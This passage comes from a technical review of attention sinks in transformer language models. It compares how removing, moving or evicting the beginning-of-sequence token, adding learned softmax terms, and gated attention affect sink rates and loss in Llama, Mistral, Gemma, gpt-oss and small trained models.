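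| Model | BOS | All layers | Layers 1 and 2 | Layer 3 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 93.69% | 68% | 95.39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 89.40% | 0% | 95.35% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 96.14% | 89% | 96.71% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 89.78% | 0% | 96.69% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | 90.32% | 82% | 91.53% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | No | 79.49% | 0% | 90.85% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Yes | 87.45% | 81% | 87.91% |
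| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | No | 1.87% | 1% | 1.92% |

In the Llama models, almost all of the drop is in the first two layers, where the sink disappears completely. Llama-3.2-1B has the largest overall drop mainly because it has only 16 layers, so those two are a larger share of the total.

These Llama models therefore seem to form sinks in two ways. BOS always has the same embedding, so heads in the first two layers can learn to recognise it directly. An ordinary first token stands out only after the feed-forward network in layer 2 has amplified it, which happens after that layer's attention step.

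Removing the BOS token barely changes Llama-2-7B's sink rate, which Kiya and colleagues measured at 93.21% with the token and 93.05% without it. The model's bottom two layers attend mainly to recent tokens, and the other 30 contain 93.75% of its heads, so nearly all the heads above layer 2 have a sink in both cases.

Removing BOS made the Llama models slightly worse at predicting text. Loss rose from 2.66 to 2.79 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.22 to 3.32 in Llama-3.2-1B. The missing early sinks could be responsible, but so could the unfamiliar input format. In Mistral, which lost nearly all of its first-position sink, loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, a 5% reduction in perplexity.

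### Repeating the BOS token

Peng and colleagues also repeated the first token up to eight times. This token was BOS in the runs with BOS and the first token of the text in the runs without it. They excluded the predictions at the repeated tokens from the loss.

| Model | One BOS | Eight BOS | No BOS, first token once | No BOS, first token eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.66 | 2.93 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
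| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.22 | 3.92 | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 2.44 | 2.91 | 2.39 | 2.44 |

Extra copies of BOS hurt every model more than extra copies of an ordinary token do. Peng and colleagues conclude that a sink based on position is a more stable, content-free target for attention than one based on the BOS embedding.

Part of the damage may come from having too many sinks. Under rotary encoding, the copies at the start have the same hidden state, so each can attract as much attention as a single sink. In head A from the four-token example, the last token gives 29% of its attention to words other than the sink. With eight equally strong sinks, that share would fall to about 5%, and the head would pass on much less information. This would also explain why repeating an ordinary token hardly affects Mistral, where the first token isn't a sink without BOS.

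It doesn't explain why BOS is more harmful than an ordinary token in the Llama models. One likely reason is that BOS is also a sink in layers 1 and 2, so extra copies weaken heads there too. Another is that ordinary text sometimes repeats a word but hardly ever has eight BOS tokens in a row. The experiment can't separate these reasons from the one Peng and colleagues give.

### Training with BOS always first

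Released models differ in too many ways to show what makes a model depend on BOS. To test this, Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens each and varied how the models used BOS.

| BOS in training | Input in the test | Sink rate at position 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | BOS and text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Always first | Text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |
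| Absent | Text only | 65.15% | about 2.7 |

In a model that always had BOS first in training, removing BOS eliminates the sink at the first position and raises perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. The model trained without BOS uses the first text token as its sink and predicts text about as well as the first model does with BOS.

In both models, the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its attention output isn't mixed with information from other tokens. If the first token is always BOS, training can build the sink around the BOS embedding, and the sink need not work for other tokens. If the first token varies, the model needs a signal that any first token can carry, such as this unmixed output.

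Barbero and colleagues also tried intra-document masking. Unlike an ordinary causal mask, it stops tokens from attending to earlier, unrelated documents packed into the same training sequence. When BOS was fixed at the start of each sequence, the model still depended on it completely. When BOS marked the start of each document but a sequence could begin partway through one, removing BOS weakened the sink but hardly changed the loss. Training on some sequences that did not start with BOS was apparently enough to make the model robust to its removal.

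Larger models also learn a sink without BOS, though possibly more slowly. Peng and colleagues trained models with about 1 billion parameters with and without BOS. After 20 billion tokens, the sink rate was 36.33% with BOS and 10.34% without. After 100 billion, it was 76.58% with BOS and 79.89% without, and the two models had nearly the same accuracy on most test sets. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, the model with BOS scored 59.13% and the one without scored 59.03%.

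Their explanation for the slower start is that the first position also has to predict the next token. After BOS, the best prediction is always the same distribution of opening tokens, but after an ordinary first token it depends on that token. Learning this dependence may interfere with building the sink. However, the difference at 20 billion tokens comes from one run of each kind, and sink rates at that stage are sensitive to the learning rate.

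### Where the sink goes in released models

A model with a sink rate of zero at position 1 can still have a sink elsewhere. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) looked at all positions in the short text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." The table shows which tokens had massive activations in the middle of each model.

| Model | Without BOS | With BOS first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | "Summer" and the first full stop | BOS and the first full stop |
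| Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-3 | "Summer" | BOS |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, Mixtral-8x7B | The first full stop | BOS |
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B | None | BOS |

In Mistral and Mixtral, the sink is on BOS when it is present and on the first full stop when it is missing. Sun and colleagues had seen a similar shift in Mixtral, where some massive activations moved to BOS once they added it. In the two Gemma-2 models, no other token becomes the sink without BOS, and the heads attend mainly to recent tokens.

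Other tests of Gemma gave consistent results. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) report that Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have no massive activations without BOS. Removing it also worsened perplexity in every Gemma model they tested. Gemma 3 keeps some massive activations without BOS, but they are much smaller.

Barbero and colleagues plotted the attention of four Gemma 7B heads on a short greeting, with and without BOS. Attention concentrated on BOS when it was present but was much more evenly spread without it. This fits the paper's account that sinks limit over-mixing. Gemma therefore behaves like the small models in which BOS was always first, although four heads on one sentence only illustrate this.

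Owen and colleagues also trained a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters, adding BOS to the start of every document. With BOS in the input, attention concentrated on it in all layers. Without it, attention was less concentrated and split between the first token and the full stop. This combines what Oh and colleagues saw in Llama and Mistral, and suggests that a model can learn more than one substitute for BOS.

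### Does a sliding window explain Mistral?

Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's behaviour to sliding-window attention. In their account, the window moves past the first token during training, so Mistral never learns a sink based on position. It relies on the BOS embedding instead and learns other ways to switch heads off.

But Mistral-7B-v0.3 doesn't use a sliding window. The original model, v0.1, had a window of 4,096 tokens, according to Mistral AI's *Announcing Mistral 7B*. The company dropped the window in v0.2 (*Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2*), and the only change it lists for v0.3 is a larger vocabulary (*Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3*). The behaviour could still come from the window if the company made v0.2 by training v0.1 further, but neither model card specifies whether it did.

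The explanation is also inconsistent, because BOS is the first token and a window that hides the first position hides BOS too. If being unable to attend to the first position prevented Mistral from learning a position-based sink, it should have prevented a BOS-based one as well. Moreover, the small sliding-window models that Gu and colleagues trained did develop a sink at position 1 for the tokens that could still attend to it.

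Mixtral behaves like Mistral, even though an employee of the company writes in TimeRobber (2023), *Update config.json*, that it doesn't use sliding-window attention. This looks like further evidence against the window, but Mixtral may not be an independent case. Oh and colleagues list the feed-forward units that respond most strongly to BOS in the layer that creates the massive activations. Unit 7310 in layer 2 tops the list for both Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Mixtral. Each of these feed-forward networks has 14,336 units, so a coincidence is very unlikely. Mixtral probably started from Mistral's weights and could have inherited its dependence on BOS.

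A simpler explanation for the missing first-position sink is that Mistral, like the fixed-BOS models, nearly always had BOS first in training. Llama-2's developers, according to Xiao and colleagues, added BOS before cutting the text into chunks, so most of its training sequences began with an arbitrary token. Llama-2 therefore had to learn a sink that worked for any first token, which Mistral may never have needed. This remains a hypothesis because Mistral AI doesn't appear to have published how it placed BOS in training.

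### Why Mistral still predicts well

Removing BOS ruins the predictions of the fixed-BOS models, raising their loss by almost 5, but it lowers Mistral's loss by 0.05. No experiment has directly explained this difference.

Mistral probably needs a sink, since with BOS present it depends heavily on the state that makes BOS one. Owen and colleagues left BOS in the input of Mistral-7B-v0.3 and set the massive activations to zero where they first appeared. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.99 to about 26 million, but it stayed at 4.99 when they replaced the activations with their average values instead.

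The most plausible explanation is that another token becomes the sink when BOS is missing. Oh and colleagues found that in v0.1 the first full stop became the sink. Kiya and colleagues measured v0.3 without BOS and found sink rates of 3.43% at position 1 and 3.73% at position 16, which is consistent with this explanation. A sink at the first full stop or a similar token would vary in position between texts, so the average rate at any single position would be low. In the Llama models, by contrast, the rate at position 16 was below 1%.

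This would also explain why zeroing the massive activations is so much worse than deleting BOS. A full stop seems to become a sink only if there is no BOS before it. When BOS is present but loses its massive activations partway through the computation, the model has already processed the full stops as ordinary tokens, and no token is left to replace BOS as the sink.

The sliding window may explain why Mistral still works without BOS, though not why it lacks a sink at position 1. In v0.1, a token more than 4,096 positions into a sequence couldn't attend directly to BOS, so training would have favored learning a substitute. The small models with a fixed BOS could always attend to it, so they didn't need to learn one.

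This account still has gaps. The evidence for the full stop comes from one short text in v0.1. Barbero and colleagues measured only the first position in their models, so they could have missed a weak substitute. The models also differ greatly in size. Researchers could test the explanation by measuring the sink rate at every position in Mistral-7B-v0.3 without BOS, then removing the punctuation as well. If the full stop is the substitute, the loss should rise sharply.

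### Evicting the first tokens from memory

Deleting BOS from the input is different from evicting it. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Eviction deletes some of these stored vectors to save memory, after the model has used them to process later tokens.

When a researcher deletes BOS from the input, the next token becomes the first and, in a Llama model, the new sink. Evicting BOS from the key-value cache can instead leave a Llama model without a sink. The earliest remaining token keeps the key and value that the model computed when that token could still attend to earlier tokens, so the model never processed it as the first token.

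The remaining tokens then share the attention that would have gone to the sink. Evicting "The" from head A in the four-token example raises the weight on each of the other three words from 0.10 to 0.33. In a head that gives 98% of its attention to the sink, the other weights would become 50 times as large.

In 2023, Xiao and colleagues measured the damage from dropping the initial tokens, using models that are now several generations old. Each model processed 400,000 tokens of books and kept only a fixed number in memory, 4,096 for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others. The table shows perplexity when the tokens in memory included none, one, two or four of the initial tokens.

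| Model | Encoding | None | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Rotary | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |
| Pythia-12B | Rotary | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | Rotary | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| MPT-7B | ALiBi | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |

Evicting the initial tokens worsens every model's predictions, but the encoding doesn't determine by how much. The three rotary models include both the least and the most affected, and MPT, which uses ALiBi, falls between them. In MPT, Falcon and Pythia, keeping a single initial token restores the predictions almost completely.

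Xiao and colleagues also compared eviction with recomputing all the hidden states from the most recent tokens at every step. Recomputing gives the model the same recent text as eviction but makes the earliest token in that text a real first token. Predictions remained good, nearly matching those of the method that keeps four initial tokens. Good predictions therefore require a working sink, not information from the start of the book.

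Xiao and colleagues numbered the tokens by their place in memory, not in the book, so the first token never appeared more than about 2,000 positions away, or 4,000 for Llama-2. The results therefore don't show that a sink can attract attention from 400,000 tokens away. This matters most for ALiBi, where a slope of 1/256 gives a penalty of at most 8 within the 2,048 tokens in memory but would give more than 1,500 at a distance of 400,000 tokens.

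Llama-2-7B benefits from keeping up to four initial tokens. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models spread the sink over several tokens when no single token always comes first in training. To test this, they trained three models of 160 million parameters: an ordinary one, one with an extra trainable token at the start of every training sample, and one with a modified softmax. The table gives the perplexity of the first two on the first book in the test set, with 1,024 tokens in memory:

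| Initial tokens kept | Ordinary model | Model with a fixed first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.87 | 1,235 |
| One | 18.49 | 18.01 |
| Two | 18.05 | 18.01 |

The model with a fixed first token needs only that token, but losing it is far more damaging. This matches what Barbero and colleagues found when they deleted BOS, although eviction works differently from deletion. In both cases, the model came to depend on the token because it was always at the start during training.

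Some newer designs give a head another way to do nothing. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes one in which an input-controlled gate can shrink a head's output to almost zero. Peng and colleagues trained a model of this kind with about 1 billion parameters, and its sink rate was 0.51%, compared with 54.11% for an ordinary model at the same learning rate. Evicting the first token should do much less harm in such a model because few heads rely on it.

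## Moving the beginning-of-sequence token, and training a sink elsewhere

Deleting BOS also puts another token in first position. Moving BOS further into the text separates the effect of removing BOS from the effect of changing the first token. In the Llama models, both the moved BOS and the ordinary token that replaces it at position 1 become sinks. In Mistral, the sink mostly moves with BOS.

### Moving BOS in trained models

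Kiya and colleagues swapped BOS with the token at position 16 in 100 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens. They used the three models in their set whose tokenizers add BOS automatically. With BOS in its usual place, the sink rate at position 16 was at most 0.01%.

| Model | Position 1, BOS first | Position 1, BOS at 16 | Position 16, BOS at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.21% | 91.78% | 75.97% |
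| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.79% | 88.56% | 43.12% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 98.33% | 16.75% | 63.76% |

After the swap, the token at position 1 has an ordinary embedding but can attend only to itself, so its output is unmixed, while BOS keeps its special embedding at position 16 but can attend to 15 earlier tokens. In the Llama models, either an unmixed output or the BOS embedding is enough to produce a sink. In Mistral, sinks depend mainly on token identity. Forcing an ordinary token at position 16 to attend only to itself gave Mistral a sink rate of 15.09% there, about a quarter of the rate BOS produces at the same position.

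The two triggers seem to work at different depths. In Llama-3.2-3B, the moved BOS was a sink from layer 1, before the feed-forward network that amplifies an ordinary first token. In Llama-2-7B, the moved BOS showed massive activations in layer 2 and became a sink in layer 3, so it is probably amplified in the same way as an ordinary first token. In Mistral, the sink came before the massive activations, which suggests that some heads recognise the BOS embedding directly.

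The rates at position 1 may exaggerate how much attention the old sink keeps. The first 15 tokens can't attend to a BOS at position 16, and they supply nearly a quarter of the 64 weights in the average for position 1. If all 15 gave position 1 their full attention, the other 49 tokens would need to give it only about 9% each for a head to pass the threshold of 0.3. Averaging over tokens 16 to 64 alone would show how evenly the two sinks share attention once both are available.

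The same bias makes a related result more convincing. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) replaced one token of a text with the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which normally marks the end of a document, and checked which token received the most attention, averaged over the tokens that could attend to it. Without EOS, the first token was the strongest sink in 58% of cases. EOS was the strongest in 88% of cases when it stood a quarter of the way into the text, 91% at the midpoint and 95% at three quarters, even though most of the tokens counted for position 1 in that last case came before EOS and couldn't attend to it.

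A model can have several sinks in a long text if a special token used in its training recurs. Kim and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model with EOS tokens between documents and found that these tokens made up 58% of its strongest sinks outside position 1.

### Changing the training text

The swaps show what a trained model responds to. Gu and colleagues also studied how training determines where the sink forms, by changing the first few tokens of every sequence used to train their 60-million-parameter rotary models. They either drew tokens at random from the vocabulary or put the same token in one position every time.

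| Change to every training sequence | Sink rate at position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.18% | not given | not given |
| Random token at position 1 | 27.03% | not given | not given |
| Random token at position 2 | 20.99% | not given | not given |
| Random tokens at positions 1 and 2 | 1.98% | 14.08% | not given |
| Fixed token at position 1 | 74.11% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
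| Fixed token at position 2 | 0.00% | 69.03% | 0.00% |
| Fixed token at position 3 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 69.64% |

Random tokens at both positions moved the sink to position 2, which Gu and colleagues don't explain. Part of the reason may be what each position has to predict. Peng and colleagues argued that a first token can become a sink more easily if its best prediction is always the same. When only one of the two tokens is random, only position 1 meets this condition. When both are random, both positions meet it, so position 2 could also become the sink. That doesn't explain why the sink moves there, since only position 1 has an unmixed output. With more random tokens, the sink tended to disappear.

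A fixed token has a much stronger effect. When it was at position 2 or 3, no head had a sink at position 1, although the causal mask still gave the first token an unmixed output. Learning one constant embedding is presumably easier for the model than detecting an unmixed output. That would also explain why the sink rates are about four times the ordinary model's.

Training a model to put its sink on another token works only near the start of the text. Fu and colleagues trained models with a fixed mask token at different positions. At position 2, the mask token replaced the first token as the sink, but from about position 16 onward, the first token was still the sink.

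One likely reason is that the tokens before the fixed one also need a sink. When the fixed token is at position 3, only two tokens cannot use it as a sink. When it is at position 16, there are 15 such tokens, and a model that learns a first-position sink for them can use that sink for the rest of the text. If this is right, the limit of about 16 may depend on the model and its training. The limit also applies only to where a sink forms during training. Once a model has learned to treat EOS as a sink, an EOS token can act as one even halfway through a text.

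### Changing which tokens can attend to each other

In another experiment, Gu and colleagues removed the causal mask from the first five tokens, so that each could attend to all five. They computed the training loss only on the predictions of later tokens. The model still had a single sink, with massive activations, but the sink could be any of the five tokens.

This is strong evidence that the mask normally fixes the sink's place. The first token's output now included information from other tokens, and the sink was no longer tied to position 1. Rotary encoding could still have helped distinguish the five tokens, because the first has neighbours on only one side and the third has them on both, but this evidently wasn't enough to keep the sink at position 1. However, the experiment also changed the training loss so that the model didn't have to predict anything within the prefix, which may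 have left all five tokens equally able to act as the sink.

With sliding windows, the sink stayed at the first token of the whole sequence, but small windows prevented it from forming. With a window of 64 tokens, only 3% of the tokens in a 2,048-token sequence can attend to position 1, so a sink there would be of little use to the model.

### A sink outside the text

Developers can also give a model something other than text to attend to. Xiao and colleagues put a trainable token at the start of every sequence, and Sun and colleagues added an extra key and value to each head of GPT-2. Gu and colleagues compared these designs in their small models and added two of their own.

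| Addition to the model | Sink rate on the addition | Sink rate on the first text token |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 18.18% |
| Trained token before the text | 74.12% | 0.00% |
| Trained key and value in each head | 72.76% | 0.04% |
| Trained key, with its value fixed at zero | 73.34% | 0.00% |
| Trained value only, added to the head's output | not applicable | 17.53% |

All five models predicted text about equally well. Every addition that included a key became the sink, while adding only a value made almost no difference. A sink therefore needs a key that attracts queries, but it doesn't have to contribute any information.

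The trained token still developed massive activations, but the models with extra keys had none. This makes sense because a token's key has to be computed from its hidden state, while training can set an extra key directly, so no layer has to build up a large hidden state.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether the sink's value has to be small. They fixed the extra key's value at different lengths, always along the first coordinate:

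| Length of the value | Sink rate on the extra key | Sink rate on the first text token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.34% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 70.03% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 44.43% | 3.71% |
| 20 | 1.51% | 25.88% |

When the extra key has a long value vector, attending to it adds a large vector to the head's output whether or not the head needs it. In that case, the sink returned to the first text token, whose value vector can shrink during training. This is better evidence for the purpose of a sink than the short value vectors in released models, because the experiment changed only the value vector's length.

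The extra key can be a sink even when training adjusts only one of its coordinates. When Gu and colleagues set the rest to zero, the key was still a sink in 32.18% of heads, compared with 4.74% for the first text token.

### Learned softmax terms in gpt-oss

The term exp b from the earlier example, which gpt-oss adds to the softmax denominator, is an even simpler version. Each head has its own learned b. As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, the model discards the share of attention on this term and doesn't rescale the other weights. The term therefore works like an extra key with a value of zero, except that its score, b, is the same for every query.

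An ordinary sink has nearly the same effect. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows this by assuming that the first token's value is zero. The head's output is then an average over the other tokens, multiplied by:

1 − weight(i, 1) = 1 / [1 + exp(s(i, 1) − L)]

Here L is the logarithm of the sum of exp s(i, j) over all the other tokens. For "down" in head A, the sink's score is 3 and the three other scores are each 1, so L is 2.1 and the factor is 0.29. In gpt-oss, b can produce this reduction without any text token acting as a sink.

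The learned number did replace the first token as the attention sink in a small model. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that in models with 124 million parameters, the number reduced the first token's share of attention from 6.0% to 0.5%. The first token's value vector, unusually short in the ordinary model, also returned to about normal length.

Queipo de Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that the much larger gpt-oss-20B still has sinks at its first token, particularly in the middle layers. They suggest this is because b has no value vector. Since b can't add a vector to the head's output, the model may still need the first token for that.

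Gu and colleagues' results count against this as a general explanation, because their extra key took over the sink completely with its value fixed at zero. That key could give different queries different scores, which b can't do. But the 124-million-parameter model couldn't either, and it still lost nearly all of its first-token sink. So size or training may matter more, though there appears to be no controlled test.

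The sink in gpt-oss-20B also rises and falls from layer to layer, because layers with full attention alternate with layers that use a sliding window. Yang and Song point out that in a sliding-window layer, distant tokens can't attend to position 1. A weight of zero in such a layer therefore doesn't show that the first token has lost its sink-like state.

### Gated attention

The gate mentioned earlier, which can shrink a head's output to almost zero, comes from Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. The gated output for token i is:

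gated output(i) = σ(x(i) W_g) ⊙ output(i)

Here x(i) is the token's hidden state, W_g is a trained matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The operator ⊙ multiplies each coordinate of the output by its own gate value.

In a model with 15 billion parameters, this gate reduced the average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Other kinds of gate worked less well:

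- **One gate for all heads.** *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* cites a result from the same experiments in which the first token kept 30.1% of the attention, although the massive activations shrank.
- **A gate on the values.** Qiu and colleagues found that gating the value vectors before the attention step removed massive activations but not sinks.
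- **A gate that ignores context.** Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that strong sinks remained when the gate depended only on a token's position or its original embedding. With the embedding, the sink rate was 31.1%.

These failures fit the idea that a sink is a kind of gate. The sink lets each head reduce its output by a different amount for each token, depending on context, and another gate can replace it only if that gate is equally flexible.

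Gating weakens the sink without moving it. When Kim and colleagues moved EOS through the text in their gated model, EOS was still the strongest sink in 75% to 99% of cases, but it received only about a quarter to a third of the attention it got in the ungated model. At 2.8 billion parameters, gating reduced average attention to the first token from 14.7% to 1.1%.

It is less clear how far sinks persist in the largest gated models. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would be especially interesting to measure because it combines gating with no position encoding, though only 24 of its 93 layers use full attention and the rest use linear attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that Kimi K3's developers published benchmark scores but no sink measurements. The paper tested a gate in models of about one million parameters and could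 not reproduce the published reduction in sinks, but results from models that small are weak evidence about Kimi K3.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next also uses the gate. In Qwen3.6, a later model from the same family, Yang and Song found that the first token repeatedly entered and left sink-like states. Some form of the sink therefore remains in recent Qwen models, but this observation doesn't show how much attention it receives.

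### Making the first-position sink form sooner

Peng and colleagues tried to help models form a sink at position 1 rather than replace it. One of their methods, described earlier, reserves some coordinates of the hidden state for the first token. The other leaves the model unchanged but omits the prediction of the token after BOS from the training loss. The best prediction there is always the same, so the model loses little by not learning it. Peng and colleagues expected this to leave the BOS position free to act as a sink.

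They trained models of about 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens at three learning rates, and on 100 billion tokens in a longer run. The table compares sink rates at the usual threshold and at a slightly stricter one.

| Training run | Ordinary loss, threshold 0.3 | No loss at BOS, threshold 0.3 | Ordinary loss, threshold 0.4 | No loss at BOS, threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, rate 0.0003 | 54.11% | 50.56% | 22.73% | 38.75% |
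| 20 billion tokens, rate 0.0004 | 67.97% | 54.92% | 42.31% | 44.50% |
| 20 billion tokens, rate 0.0005 | 33.24% | 57.31% | 11.67% | 47.90% |
| 100 billion tokens | 85.57% | 72.29% | 81.34% | 69.21% |

Training with the BOS loss didn't consistently produce more sinks. In the short runs, it raised the sink rate at the usual threshold for only one of the three learning rates, but it raised the rate at the stricter threshold for all three, so the sinks it produced were often stronger. In the long training run, it lowered the rate at both thresholds, mostly in the early layers. From layer 9 on, the rates at the usual threshold were nearly equal, at 96% without the BOS loss and 97% with it. Reserving coordinates for the first token raised the sink rate in every run.

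Both methods improved average accuracy on six test sets in the short runs, but so did gating, which almost eliminated the sink:

| Training run | Ordinary model | No loss at BOS | Reserved coordinates | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, rate 0.0003 | 52.26% | 53.93% | 54.60% | 54.55% |
| 20 billion tokens, rate 0.0004 | 53.38% | 53.92% | 55.35% | 55.36% |
| 20 billion tokens, rate 0.0005 | 54.03% | 55.43% | 55.94% | 55.97% |
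| 100 billion tokens | 61.58% | 61.18% | 61.12% | 61.56% |

The results of Peng and colleagues support the claim that a model benefits from an early way to switch heads off, which is weaker than their conclusion that forming a sink earlier helps training. In the short runs, the gated models had sink rates below 1% but were as accurate as the models with reserved coordinates, which had rates above 70%. The ordinary model was also most accurate at the learning rate that gave it the fewest sinks. After 100 billion tokens, the four designs were within half a point of each other, so any benefit of an early sink seems to fade once an ordinary model has had time to form its own.
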